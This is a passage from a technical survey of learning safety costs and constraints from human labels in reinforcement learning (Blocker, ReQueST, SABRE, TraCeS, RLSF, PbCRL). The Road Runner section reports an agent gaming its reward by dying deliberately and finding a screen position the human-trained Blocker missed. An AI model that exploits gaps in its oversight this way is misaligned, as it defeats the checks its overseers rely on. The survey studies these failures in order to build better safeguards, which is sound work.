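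A large penalty without any blocking did not work as well. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was bigger than anything the agent could gain from a catastrophe, yet catastrophes continued at a low rate. In Pong, the agent seems to have forgotten what it learned about the penalty. Once it stays away from the bottom of the screen, it no longer meets examples of the penalty, and further training can erase the lesson. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it assigned to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3. Removing the Blocker once the agent seems to behave well is therefore risky if the agent is still learning.

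#### How the Road Runner agent got past the Blocker

In Road Runner, an agent can raise its score by dying at the right moment on the first level. It then repeats part of that level, where it scores more than it would on the harder second level. Training therefore reinforces any way of dying that the Blocker fails to stop.

An early version of the Blocker worked well for most of the experiment, but after 16 million frames the death rate climbed almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Through random exploration, the agent had learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker presumably failed to stop this because the position looks different from the usual ones.

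The researchers then looked through the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels, and retrained it. Deaths fell twentyfold, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. This is only one game, but the result suggests checking existing labels before collecting more. Even at the lower rate, there would be about 1,600 deaths over 16 million frames.

The Pong Blocker was much more robust. It stopped every catastrophe, even when the researchers attached it to an agent they had trained to seek out the forbidden zone. But a rule about the height of a paddle is about as simple as a safety rule can be, so the Road Runner result is probably a better guide to what happens when the hazard varies and the reward favours it.

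#### The cost of watching

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time with a short formula:

$$C = t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}}$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs for one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which multiply to 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

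The middle number was small only because the untrained agent kept heading for the forbidden zone. After about 200,000 frames it had learned to avoid the zone, and $\rho$ rose to around 100,000. If the agent had been this careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days of continuous watching (333 eight-hour shifts). Each unsafe example would have taken 22 hours to collect instead of a little over two minutes.

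Starting with a policy copied from careful human operators reduces the danger but leaves fewer unsafe examples for training the Blocker. Saunders and colleagues suggest using an agent that seeks out danger early on, while a person is there to block its unsafe actions. They also suggest letting the overseer take breaks while the agent is in familiar situations, but this requires a program that calls the overseer back before every new kind of catastrophe. A variant blocks any action that looks unfamiliar and lets a person judge it later, so nobody has to react quickly.

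Ending an unsafe run, as observers do in Feldman and colleagues' work, is easier than taking control, but it suits hazards that do little immediate damage. An observer can stop a drone that is flying too close to someone, but stopping the hospital robot after it has hit a patient is too late.

When an overseer blocks an action and labels it unsafe, that label is also a prediction, because the action never happens. If an over-cautious overseer blocks something harmless, the data will not show the mistake. Blocking also does nothing about hazards that the overseer can't see, such as the hospital's contaminated deliveries.

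### Labelling imagined behaviour

Engineers can also collect unsafe examples in a simulator, where accidents cause no real harm. They can't always build one by hand, but they can train a *world model*, a neural network that predicts what the agent will observe next after a given action. People can then label runs predicted by the model instead of real ones.

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method of this kind called ReQueST. It first trains a world model on recordings of the environment. A program then generates imagined runs, and a user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. These labels train a *reward model*, which predicts the user's judgements and so serves as both a reward and a learned cost. When the user is satisfied with the reward model, an agent uses both models to plan its actions in the real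 environment.

The program does not pick imagined runs at random. It searches for four kinds:

- **Uncertain runs**, on which several copies of the reward model disagree, so a label is likely to change the predictions.
- **Runs with high predicted reward**, which can expose behaviour that the model wrongly rates as good. In Road Runner, a search like this might have turned up the top right-hand corner before the agent did.
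- **Runs with low predicted reward**, which supply the unsafe examples that ordinary data lack.
- **Novel runs**, which differ as much as possible from those already labelled.

For each kind, the program looks for the run $\tau$ that maximises

$$J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau)$$

where $J$ measures how uncertain, good, bad or novel the run is, and $p(\tau)$ is how plausible the world model finds it. A large $\lambda$ keeps the runs realistic. A small one allows stranger and possibly more informative runs.

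In one experiment, an agent had to reach a target on a flat map while avoiding a trap. It started far from the trap during training and close to it in the final test. A script simulated the user. With ReQueST, the reward model classified every unsafe state correctly and the agent never entered the trap. Methods that labelled only real behaviour from the training environment never revealed the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019), a summary for general readers, includes a chart showing that the ReQueST agent reached the target in roughly 60 to 80% of attempts, though it always avoided the trap.

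Reddy and colleagues designed the map test as a check in which $\lambda=0$ should work and strictly realistic runs should fail. With $\lambda=0$, the program can query the user about any point on the map, including points the agent couldn't have reached. On a map this is harmless, because a user can judge any point. In a second test, a racing game with images, strictly realistic runs gave the best results.

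In these experiments, the world model's data came from random actions, which on a physical robot could cause the accidents that the method is meant to avoid. Reddy and colleagues answer that designers take this risk only once and can then reuse the world model for many tasks. They add that designers could use safe demonstrations or recordings of past failures instead.

#### A test with human contractors

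Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, tested the version that uses demonstrations. Their agent saw a simulated arena in first person and had to collect three apples, one of them behind a gate. In one set of arenas, it could fall off the edge. Twenty contractors each spent eight hours exploring as thoroughly as they could without falling, and produced about 15,000 recordings for the world model.

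Labelling took 10 person-hours, compared with 160 for exploration. Contractors watched short imagined clips and drew a curve showing how well the agent was doing at each moment, with the lowest possible value whenever it came too close to the edge. They first did this for 500 clips of random behaviour. The researchers trained a reward model on these curves, used it to compose 200 clips with very high or very low predicted reward, and had the contractors rate those too.

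ReQueST caused between 3 and 20 times fewer falls during training than a standard reinforcement learning agent, which even in the best case fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. All the falls during ReQueST's training were mistakes the contractors made while exploring. When the researchers removed every recording that contained a fall and repeated the whole process, the final agent was about as safe as before, because the contractors had marked the area near the edge as bad. However, the ReQueST agent collected an average of two apples, while the standard agent collected all three.

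Rahtz and colleagues point out that some hazards have no such warning zone. A robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe the moment its grip opens. They suggest training on a cheap substitute, such as plastic cups, and hoping the model generalises.

The agent did much worse when contractors used three labels (good, neutral and unsafe) instead of curves, and barely managed to collect one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, so the reward model had almost no examples of success. When the relevant events are rare, the task is harder to learn, as is the danger.

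The 170 hours do not include the agent runs used to choose the training settings. The researchers found no reliable way to compare reward models offline, so they ran agents in the arena and compared their performance. They acknowledge that this would not be possible in a real-world setting. A team with a physical robot would need another way to choose settings, or would have to accept some accidents in the process.

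#### When the imagined outcome is wrong

In 2022 the imagined clips were blurry, and apples sometimes disappeared and reappeared. World models have become much better since then. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) adapted a video-generation model to predict what a two-armed robot's cameras would show. The team checked the predictions against more than 1,600 real trials. The model ranked different versions of the robot's policy accurately but underestimated how often they would succeed. An image editor can add a hazard, such as a knife or a person's hand, to a photograph of the robot's table, so nobody has to put a real one there. The team used these edited scenes for red-teaming, a deliberate search for failures, and reproduced some of the unsafe behaviour on real robots.

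A realistic video can still show the wrong outcome. Suppose the hospital robot brushes against an oxygen cylinder in an imagined clip and the cylinder stays upright, when a real one would fall. A careful labeller will mark the clip safe because nothing bad happens in it, but the same contact would be unsafe in the hospital.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes how safety systems that rely on a world model can fail in situations outside the model's training recordings. The model can predict overly optimistic outcomes in these situations, and the safety system then fails to prevent even kinds of failure that appeared in training.

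A common safeguard is to train several models and distrust predictions on which they disagree, but the models may all be wrong in the same way. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) simulated a car that crosses a slippery patch and moves 1.5 times as fast there as it did in the training data. The models disagreed little even though their predictions were wrong. Comparing the predictions with the car's subsequent observations revealed the error. The equivalent check for imagined clips is to act out a sample of them under controlled conditions, for instance with an empty cylinder, and see whether the outcomes match the clips.

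### Asking only about doubtful cases

An overseer spends much of their time on actions that are clearly safe. *Active learning* methods choose which examples to send to the labeller. A simple example is Chirra and colleagues' rule of returning to the labeller when a run contains enough unfamiliar states. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) presents SABRE, a method with a proof of safety.

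The designers begin with a family $\mathcal F$ of candidate safety functions. Each candidate marks every combination of state and action as safe or unsafe. Labels then eliminate candidates, and those that remain after a set of labels $\mathcal D$ are

$$\mathcal V(\mathcal D)=\{f\in\mathcal F:\ f(s,a)=c\ \text{ for every labelled }(s,a,c)\in\mathcal D\}$$

where $c$ is the label given to action $a$ in state $s$. If all remaining candidates mark an action as safe, the agent may take it. If they disagree, SABRE asks the labeller, and the agent does not take the action in the meantime.

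Suppose the hospital needs a speed limit for a corridor, and each candidate rule treats speeds up to some limit as safe and higher speeds as unsafe. A labeller has judged 0.5 metres per second safe and 1.5 unsafe. All the remaining candidates give the same answer for speeds outside this range, so labels there would not help choose between them. A label for 1.0 halves the range, and ten labels chosen this way narrow it to about a millimetre per second. The robot never has to drive at the speeds being labelled, because the labeller judges what would happen if it did.

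SABRE also trains the agent to reach states where the remaining candidates disagree about whether some action is safe, using only policies that every remaining candidate classifies as safe. For the cleaning robot in the paper's running example, this might mean driving to a safe distance from a staircase and having its owner say later whether going further was acceptable. Labelling takes place between runs, so nobody has to watch in real time. After several rounds, SABRE trains the agent on its actual task.

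If the assumptions hold, the agent is certain never to take an unsafe action, during training or afterwards. With high probability, the final policy also earns a reward within a chosen margin $\epsilon$ of the best safe policy's. The number of runs grows at least in proportion to $1/\epsilon$, but the number of labels grows only with $\log(1/\epsilon)$, leaving aside smaller terms. Making the margin ten times smaller therefore takes at least ten times as many runs but adds only a fixed number of labels. In a small simulated test with 7,000 runs of five steps each, SABRE needed labels for about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered. It took no unsafe actions, and its final reward was close to the best possible.

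#### What the guarantee depends on

The proof requires the true safety function to be in the family $\mathcal F$. Bennett and colleagues call this a major limitation. Their test met this requirement by design, because they defined safety with the same kind of linear rule that SABRE was fitting.

Agreement among the candidates is informative only if one of them is right. In the speed-limit example, suppose that 0.4 metres per second is safe on a dry floor but makes the robot slide on a wet one. Every candidate that fits the labels classifies 0.4 as safe, because 0.5 was labelled safe. SABRE therefore doesn't request a label before the robot drives at 0.4 on the wet floor and slides.

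Designers can reduce this risk with a broader family, for instance one in which the limit may depend on the state of the floor. But with more candidates there is more disagreement among them, so the agent needs more labels. If every function is a candidate, the agent can learn nothing about an action from labels on other actions, so it can safely take only actions that somebody has already approved.

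SABRE also assumes correct labels. One mistaken label permanently eliminates the true function, and Ghafouri and colleagues found that people often contradict themselves. A practical version would need repeated labels for important cases, which would reduce the saving.

Finally, SABRE needs a fallback policy that is always safe, such as standing still for a vacuum cleaner. Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024), in *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, object that many systems have no such policy. For example, even a racing driver has no safe action when a car is a metre from a brick wall at 100 kilometres an hour. Their method, LoBiSaRL, therefore has to keep the agent out of such situations.

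LoBiSaRL replaces the always-safe fallback with other assumptions. Designers must know a conservative policy that keeps the state from changing much in one step, such as driving slowly at a constant speed. Similar states and actions must have similar safety-relevant features, and the probability that an action is safe must depend on a weighted sum of those features. At each step, the algorithm makes a pessimistic estimate of the current safety margin, subtracts the most that the margin could shrink by the end of the run, and allows an action only if enough margin is left. The guarantee covers the rest of the run, but it holds with high probability, whereas SABRE's is certain.

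Wachi and colleagues tested LoBiSaRL in 100 randomly generated grid worlds. It took no unsafe actions and earned 76% of the reward of an agent that ignored safety. A version that checked only the next step earned 86% but averaged 3.3 unsafe actions. As in the SABRE test, the researchers generated the safety rule to match the method's assumptions. LoBiSaRL tolerates some label noise, but it receives a label after every action, so it doesn't save the labeller any work.

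The hazard determines which assumptions are easier to accept. The hospital robot can nearly always stop safely, which favours SABRE. LoBiSaRL's smoothness assumption looks reasonable for speed near a wall but not for contamination, since a single step through the door of an isolation ward takes the robot from safe to unsafe.

### Logs and incident records

Many organisations already have unsafe examples in their archives, and using them causes no new harm, but ordinary logs mostly record successful work. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (Quessy, Richardson and East, 2025) studies methods that learn a set of safe states from recordings before the agent starts to practise. These methods need recordings of the goal being reached and of rules being broken deliberately to learn where the safe region ends.

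Too little data can also make an agent too cautious to do its task. In a simulated task where the agent had to steer around a block, it couldn't earn any reward with fewer than 125 recordings. It often failed to reach the goal, the region it treated as safe shrank with further training, and eventually it hardly left its starting position. After Quessy and colleagues changed the training method to discard recent batches of unsuccessful runs, 25 recordings were enough.

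The researchers also generated unsafe recordings automatically. A program learned several ways of moving, started from random positions, and kept the runs that hit the block. This took 4 million training steps for a very simple task, and the researchers expect that number to rise steeply for harder ones. The method also works only where collisions are harmless and a program can detect them. If nobody can specify the hazard, a person would still have to label the runs.

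Incident reports cover harm that actually happened, but they usually lack the data needed to train a learned cost. A report might record that the robot hit a trolley outside the kitchen at 10.40, but a training example needs the robot's states and actions in the seconds before the collision. If the robot overwrites its sensor data every night, those will be lost by the time anyone reads the report. Automatically saving the last few minutes of data after every emergency stop, complaint or reported injury is an easy precaution.

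Reports also leave out the runs in which nothing happened. If 30 of 40 reported collisions took place just outside the kitchen, the spot may be dangerous, or the robot may spend three quarters of its time there. Designers need logs of ordinary runs at the same site to tell the difference. Minor harm also often goes unreported, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that a kind of behaviour is safe.

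Despite these gaps, records of harm, unlike the other sources, don't depend on anyone recognising the danger while watching the robot. The hospital's infection-control team may record a cluster of cases on the ward next to the isolation ward without suspecting the robot. If designers compare the dates with the robot's route logs, they may find that it often went from one ward to the other shortly before the cases appeared. That would give them a reason to swab its wheels, but it wouldn't show that the robot carried the bacteria, because staff and visitors use the same corridor. The designers shouldn't label those runs unsafe yet.

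## Fitting a cost to labelled behaviour

Training an agent within a budget requires a cost for every step, but labellers usually judge whole runs or long segments. The fitting procedure compares many runs to assign credit to individual steps. A step that occurs often in unsafe runs and rarely in safe ones is probably related to the harm.

### Why a run's label is hard to divide among its steps

Under the labelling rule that Chirra and colleagues use, a segment is safe only if all its steps are safe. If a model gives each step its own probability of being safe, these probabilities multiply:

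$$p(\text{segment is safe})=\prod_{t=i}^{j}p(s_t,a_t)$$

Here the segment runs from step $i$ to step $j$, and $p(s_t,a_t)$ is the estimated probability that action $a_t$ is safe in state $s_t$. A segment of three steps with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.50 is safe with a probability of 0.49.

The textbook way to fit such a model is *maximum likelihood*, which adjusts the step probabilities until the labels that people gave are as probable as possible. With $p_t$ as shorthand for $p(s_t,a_t)$, and $y$ equal to 1 for a safe label and 0 for an unsafe one, the loss to minimise for each segment is

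$$-\,y\log\prod_t p_t\;-\;(1-y)\log\Big(1-\prod_t p_t\Big)$$

Safe labels are easy to train on because the logarithm of a product is a sum, so each safe label pushes every step's probability towards 1. Unsafe labels on long segments are harder to learn from. An untrained network might give every step a 0.5 probability of being safe. Over 20 steps the product is about one in a million, so the model already rates the segment as almost certainly unsafe, and an unsafe label hardly changes the model. At this stage, the gradient on each step's probability is about a million times as large for a safe label as for an unsafe one.

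After many safe labels, the imbalance reverses. If all 20 probabilities reach 0.9999, an unsafe label produces a gradient on each of them about 500 times as large as a safe label does. Training can therefore swing between barely responding to unsafe labels and overreacting to them. With 1,000 steps, each with a probability of 0.5, the product is about $10^{-301}$, which rounds to zero in the arithmetic neural networks normally use.

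### Copying a segment's label to each of its steps

Chirra and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), avoids the unstable term by replacing $1-\prod_t p_t$, the probability that at least one step is unsafe, with $\prod_t(1-p_t)$, the probability that every step is unsafe. Few unsafe segments consist entirely of unsafe steps, but the change makes the problem much easier because designers can give every step its segment's label and train an ordinary classifier on the steps. Chirra and colleagues prove that the new loss is never smaller than the original one, so a low value of the new loss guarantees a low value of the original.

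The best possible fit to these copied labels is a simple proportion:

$$p^*(s,a)=\frac{\text{times the step occurs in safe segments}}{\text{times it occurs in safe segments}+\text{times it occurs in unsafe segments}}$$

RLSF gives a step a cost of 1 if this proportion is below one half, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the hospital robot often passes through a harmless doorway just before it enters a crowded corridor, where it sometimes hits trolleys. Of 80 segments that include the doorway, labellers marked 30 safe and 50 unsafe. The doorway scores 30/80 = 0.375, so RLSF wrongly flags it. With shorter segments, most passes through the doorway no longer share a segment with a collision. The same 80 passes now fall into 70 safe segments and 10 unsafe ones, so the score rises to 0.875 and RLSF no longer flags the doorway.

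Chirra and colleagues expect more data and shorter segments to make such false alarms rarer. More data will help only if the robot's behaviour changes, because another thousand passes by the same policy would again give a score near 0.375. A policy that had learned to drive carefully in the corridor would produce the safe segments needed to correct the doorway's score. But a policy trained to treat the doorway as dangerous may stop using it, and so produce no new evidence about it. RLSF also makes new evidence less likely because it requests labels only for runs with enough unfamiliar states, and the doorway is already familiar.

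#### What the safety guarantee presumes

If labellers make no mistakes, a truly unsafe step never occurs in a safe segment, so it scores 0 and RLSF always flags it. The learned cost can then be wrong only by assigning a cost to safe steps. Chirra and colleagues derive the corollary that any policy within the budget under the learned cost is also within it under the true cost.

The corollary assumes that every combination of state and action occurs somewhere in the labelled data. For a combination that never occurs, the proportion is zero divided by zero. A neural network will still produce a number for an unfamiliar state, but the proof doesn't cover that number. The network must also reproduce the proportions accurately for the states that do occur.

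Correct labels are just as important. Suppose 80 segments contain an unsafe step, and labellers overlook the harm in 30 of them. The step scores 0.375, the same as the harmless doorway, so RLSF flags both. It cannot distinguish a safe step that often appears in unsafe segments from an unsafe step that labellers sometimes miss. If labellers overlook the harm in 50 of the 80 segments, the score rises to 0.625 and RLSF wrongly treats the step as safe. The method can therefore tolerate occasional oversights, but it fails when labellers usually miss a hazard. The hospital's short cut through the isolation ward is such a hazard, and it would score close to 1.

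#### How coarse the labels were

RLSF performed well in Chirra and colleagues' simulated tests, but the labels were much finer in some tasks than in others. On seven simpler tasks, such as moving in a circle without leaving a permitted area or running below a speed limit, each label covered an entire run. On Walker2d, a two-legged runner, RLSF reached 94% of the return of the best run trained with the true cost, and 0.05% of its steps were unsafe. On Car Circle, where the overestimation was more severe, it reached only 65%. Raising the budget improved the return on Car Circle, but the guarantee still holds only if the increase is no larger than the overestimate, which designers cannot know in advance.

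The Goal and Push tasks, in which a robot must avoid small obstacles while reaching a target or moving an object, required a label for every step. The robot touches the obstacles so briefly that a longer segment would contain mostly harmless steps. The driving tasks also used one-step labels, because an untrained driver was so unsafe that every long segment would have been labelled unsafe. With no safe segments, every step scores 0.

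Designers can reuse a cost that is fitted separately. Chirra and colleagues learned a cost with a simple point-shaped robot, then used it to train a four-legged robot on the circle task with no further labels. They had left the robot's speed and acceleration out of the cost's inputs so that the cost would transfer. The four-legged robot took unsafe steps 0.18% of the time, compared with 0.63% for one trained on the true cost, and earned about three quarters as much return.

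### Following the probability that a run is still safe

Low, Gong and Kumar keep the product rule in TraCeS and fit it directly. They add logarithms instead of multiplying small numbers and cap each step's contribution, so the total stays within a range a computer can handle. Unlike RLSF, TraCeS has no access to the budget.

TraCeS estimates the probability $\hat P_t$ that a run has not yet broken the unknown limit by step $t$. The credit for step $t$ is the ratio of successive probabilities, and the cost is the negative logarithm of that ratio:

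$$\text{credit}_t=\frac{\hat P_t}{\hat P_{t-1}},\qquad \text{cost}_t=-\ln(\text{credit}_t)$$

with $\hat P$ equal to 1 before the run starts. Suppose the probabilities over four steps are 0.98, 0.97, 0.40 and 0.39.

| Step | Probability that the run is still safe | Credit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.980 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.412 | 0.886 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.975 | 0.025 |

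Step 3 receives about 94% of the total cost. Step 4 receives almost none because it adds little to the evidence, although the run is probably unsafe by then. If the run were labelled "unsafe", RLSF would copy that label to all four steps.

The probability can never rise, so the method suits violations that later actions cannot undo. Low and colleagues give crashes and entry into a forbidden region as examples. The method would suit a hospital robot less well if the rule allowed the robot to block a fire door briefly and then move away.

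A sharp fall in the probability shows when a run became unacceptable, which may be after the action that made this inevitable. With the bag of sweets, frequent labels would place the fall when the sweets appeared on the table, several steps after the arm yanked the bag. Training can still discourage the yank, because the agent learns to avoid actions that lead to later costs.

In the TraCeS experiments, the learned cost tended to peak near the step at which the total true cost first crossed the limit, even though each earlier unsafe step had added the same amount to the total. Low and colleagues therefore describe the learned costs as a surrogate that is useful for control and don't claim to have recovered the hidden true costs.

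#### Why labels cannot determine both the cost and the budget

A safe/unsafe label shows only which side of the limit a run fell on. Suppose labellers reject any delivery with more than five close passes. A cost of 1 per close pass with a budget of 5 fits their labels exactly, and so does a cost of 10 with a budget of 50. If all runs have 100 steps, designers can also add 0.1 to the cost of every step and 10 to the budget without changing any label.

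Low and colleagues built a comparison method that tries to learn the cost and the budget as separate numbers. It predicts that a run is safe with probability

$$\sigma\Big(\hat b-\sum_t\hat C(s_t,a_t)\Big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $\hat b$ is the learned budget and $\hat C$ the learned cost. Adding the same amount to both leaves the prediction unchanged. Low and colleagues think this may explain the method's erratic results: on average it broke the true limit on seven of twelve tasks, once by a factor of eleven.

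TraCeS avoids the problem by having designers instead specify the share $d$ of runs that should be acceptable, which means the same thing whatever the units of the hidden cost. If $d$ is 0.9, the budget in the table's units is $-\ln 0.9$, or about 0.105, and the cost of the run in the table is almost nine times that.

A policy that keeps its average learned cost within this budget will also keep the average predicted probability of an acceptable run at 0.9 or above, but a policy can meet that 0.9 target and still exceed the budget. For example, if nine of a policy's ten runs are certain to be acceptable and the tenth has a probability of 0.01, the average probability is just over 0.90 but the average cost is 0.46, so the training algorithm would reject the policy. The conversion to costs therefore makes TraCeS stricter than the designers asked for, at least if its probabilities are accurate.

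#### How well TraCeS kept within the hidden limit

Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on twelve tasks, each with a true limit of 25 unsafe steps per run that was hidden from TraCeS. Its average stayed below 25 on every task. An oracle baseline trained with the true cost exceeded 25 on five tasks, because its training method tends to oscillate around the limit. TraCeS usually earned less reward than this baseline, about 79% as much on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and 93% as much on one of the circle tasks.

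On Walker2d, RLSF earned more reward than TraCeS and took almost no unsafe steps. However, Low and colleagues gave RLSF the true budget, and it used more than two and a half times as many labelled runs as TraCeS.

The paper's title refers to trajectory-level labels, but in most of these experiments TraCeS received 20 to 50 labels per run, one every 20 steps on some tasks and every 5 on others. If a run is acceptable at step 20 and unacceptable at step 40, the violation must lie between them. When Low and colleagues gave a single label at the end of each run, with 5,000 labelled runs per task, the average cost was 16.6, 6.2 and 26.6 on three tasks and 50.8, twice the limit, on HalfCheetah. A team that plans to label only whole runs can expect results closer to these than to those with many labels per run.

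The choice of runs to label also mattered. With only 1,000 labelled runs, TraCeS stayed within the limit on all twelve tasks when it selected the runs with the most uncertain cost estimates, but exceeded the limit on two when the runs were selected at random.

### Harms that depend on earlier steps

RLSF's cost depends only on the current state and action, so it cannot reflect an earlier visit to an isolation ward. TraCeS can account for such a visit because it uses a recurrent neural network to maintain a summary of the run, a short list of numbers called the *history vector*. At each step, the network combines the current state and action with the old vector to produce a new one. A second network compares the old and new vectors and outputs the credit for that step.

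The network learns what to remember by being trained to predict the labels. If the hospital labelled runs by swabbing the robot's wheels, and contaminated wheels usually followed a visit to the isolation ward, then a vector that recorded the visit would make the labels easier to predict. Training would therefore tend to store the visit, and the model could then assign a high cost when the robot entered the next ward. If the labels came from the corridor cameras instead, recording the visit would not help to predict them.

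An earlier version of the method, which Low and Kumar published in 2024, focused on rules of this kind. One rule forbade a simulated car or ball to spend more than 15% of the last 20 steps outside a permitted zone. The fourth step outside broke the rule, so whether a given step was a violation depended on the steps before it. In another task, a two-legged runner had to keep its average speed over the last 50 steps below a limit. After training on about 400,000 labelled runs per task, the safety model classified 97 to 99% of runs correctly.

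Without the history vector, the policy complied less well on three tasks. It still did reasonably well on most of the others, perhaps because the current state often partly reveals what came before. For example, a runner that is moving very fast now was probably moving fast a second ago. A past visit to the isolation ward is harder to infer, because it may leave no trace in the current state.

The number of labels it needs is a serious practical drawback of the 2024 version. A person who judged one run every ten seconds would need more than 1,100 hours to label 400,000 runs. TraCeS used about 2,600 to 8,800 labelled runs per task during training, after an initial fit to existing data.

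### Comparisons and the problem of long tails

Chirra's and Low's methods both learn from safe/unsafe labels alone. The method that Li and colleagues propose, PbCRL (Preference-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning), adds comparisons between pairs of runs. The standard way to learn from comparisons is the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula from 1952 in which the chance that a labeller prefers run $\tau_1$ to run $\tau_2$ depends on the difference between their costs:

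$$P(\tau_1\text{ preferred to }\tau_2)=\sigma\big(\hat C(\tau_2)-\hat C(\tau_1)\big)$$

Li and colleagues fix the level of the costs as well as their order by treating each safe/unsafe label as a comparison with an imaginary run exactly at the limit, whose learned cost is set to 0. The probability that a run is safe is then $\sigma(-\hat C(\tau))$. A well-fitted model gives safe runs negative costs and unsafe runs positive ones, and training constrains the average cost to be at most 0.

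This causes the underestimated average described earlier. When an unsafe run has a learned cost of 5, the model already gives it a 99.3% chance of being unsafe. Raising the cost to 50 would hardly improve the fit, so a run with 100 collisions may have a learned cost only slightly above that of a run with 30.

If eight of ten runs have a true cost of 10 and two have a true cost of 80, the average is 24, which puts the policy over a true limit of 20. A comparison model might give the eight safe runs a cost of −1 and the two unsafe runs a cost of 3.5. These costs rank and classify every run correctly, but they average −0.1, so the policy appears to comply.

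#### The dead zone

PbCRL corrects for this with a *dead zone* above the limit. For an unsafe run, it replaces $\sigma(\hat C(\tau))$, the estimated probability that the run is unsafe, with $\sigma(\hat C(\tau)-\delta)$, where $\delta > 0$. The run's cost must now exceed $\delta$ rather than 0 for the run to count as correctly classified, so training pushes the cost higher. If a dead zone of 1 raises the cost of each of the two unsafe runs in the example from 3.5 to 4.5, the average cost becomes 0.1, and the policy no longer appears to comply.

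Li and colleagues prove that the dead zone always pushes unsafe runs further up than the ordinary loss does, which gives the learned costs a heavier upper tail. They do not prove that the tail has the right length. The extra push depends on a run's learned cost and on $\delta$, and neither the comparisons nor the safety labels record how much worse one run was than another. The size of the push therefore comes from the designers' choice of $\delta$.

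In Li and colleagues' tests, 1 worked best, while 0.1 was too small to help much and 2 made the agent too cautious. They could tell because they had the true costs for comparison. During training, PbCRL also adjusts $\delta$ until the model predicts the same share of unsafe runs as in the labels. Designers can do this without the true cost, but it calibrates how often runs are unsafe, and the long tail depends on how bad the unsafe runs are. Low and colleagues suggest graded severity scores as a future extension of TraCeS, which would supply some of this missing information. For example, a hospital could ask its reviewers to score an injured patient as worse than a scuffed wall.

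#### Results on the Goal task

Li and colleagues trained agents on the Goal task with a true limit of 20. Both comparison models learned a limit of 0, while RLSF, which again had the true budget, learned a limit of 20.

| Method | Return | True cost | Learned cost | Runs classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle baseline | 23.50 | 20.70 | – | – |
| Standard comparison model | 24.26 | 26.97 | 0.12 | 85% |
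| PbCRL | 23.41 | 18.50 | 0.50 | 87% |
| RLSF | 5.78 | 8.20 | 89.52 | 83% |

The standard comparison model nearly satisfied its own constraint, but its true cost was 35% over the limit. PbCRL stayed within the true limit and earned nearly as much as the oracle baseline. The models' accuracy barely reflected this difference. On a harder task called Button, a team choosing a cost model by accuracy alone would have picked the unsafe one. The standard model classified 82% of runs correctly and PbCRL 80%, but the standard model's agent had a true cost of 50.78 against a limit of 40, while PbCRL's agent had 37.51.

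RLSF's return was poor because its learned cost was about eleven times the true cost, so its agent gave up most of the reward trying to meet a limit it had already met. Li and colleagues attribute the overestimate to labels on long segments, and the doorway example shows how such labels cause it. But Chirra and colleagues had used one-step labels on Goal because the obstacles are small, and in their tests RLSF earned a return of 24.65 with a cost of 35.08 against a looser limit of 40. The comparison is therefore good evidence that PbCRL copes better with coarse labels, but weak evidence about which method a team should use if it can label every step.

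A simpler remedy is to keep the standard comparison model and set a stricter limit. Li and colleagues tried several stricter limits on Goal and found that true cost fell, but the balance between cost and reward was worse. They also object that a designer who lacks the true costs cannot know how much stricter the limit should be. The same objection applies to the initial size of the dead zone, though PbCRL's later adjustment does use the labels.

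PbCRL's loss function has one more term, which favours learned costs that vary more between runs. If all runs have similar learned costs, the agent gets little guidance about which to prefer. Removing this term left the final true cost on Goal almost unchanged at 18.4 but reduced the return from 23.4 to 20.7.

### Stop signals and readable rules

In many organisations, a person or an automatic monitor already halts a machine when something goes wrong, and these stops are one kind of safety label. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) uses them to train an agent from existing recordings alone. Each halted run supplies one cost, at the moment of the stop, and no direct information about which earlier actions led to the stop.

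The method spreads this cost over earlier steps by *return decomposition*, a technique first developed for rewards that arrive late. In a common form, a model learns to assign each step a number so that the numbers add up to the run's total. For example, the hospital robot might speed up at step 60 and start to skid at step 85 before its monitor halts it at step 90. If speeding up at that spot often precedes a stop, and runs without the speed-up usually finish, the model can move much of the cost from step 90 to step 60. An ordinary constrained training method can then use the redistributed costs.

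Redistribution relies on the same kind of correlation as RLSF's counts, so it may assign some of the blame to a harmless doorway that the robot often passes shortly before a stop. A stop also hides what would have happened next. A halted run that would have ended in a scratched wall looks the same as one that would have injured a patient, so stop signals contain even less information about the long tail than labels on complete runs do.

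Designers who want to inspect the result can fit a rule instead of a numerical cost. The rule can be written in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about order and time, such as "after leaving an isolation ward, the robot must not enter another ward until it has passed the cleaning station". A program can take a template with blanks and search for the entries that best separate safe runs from unsafe ones.

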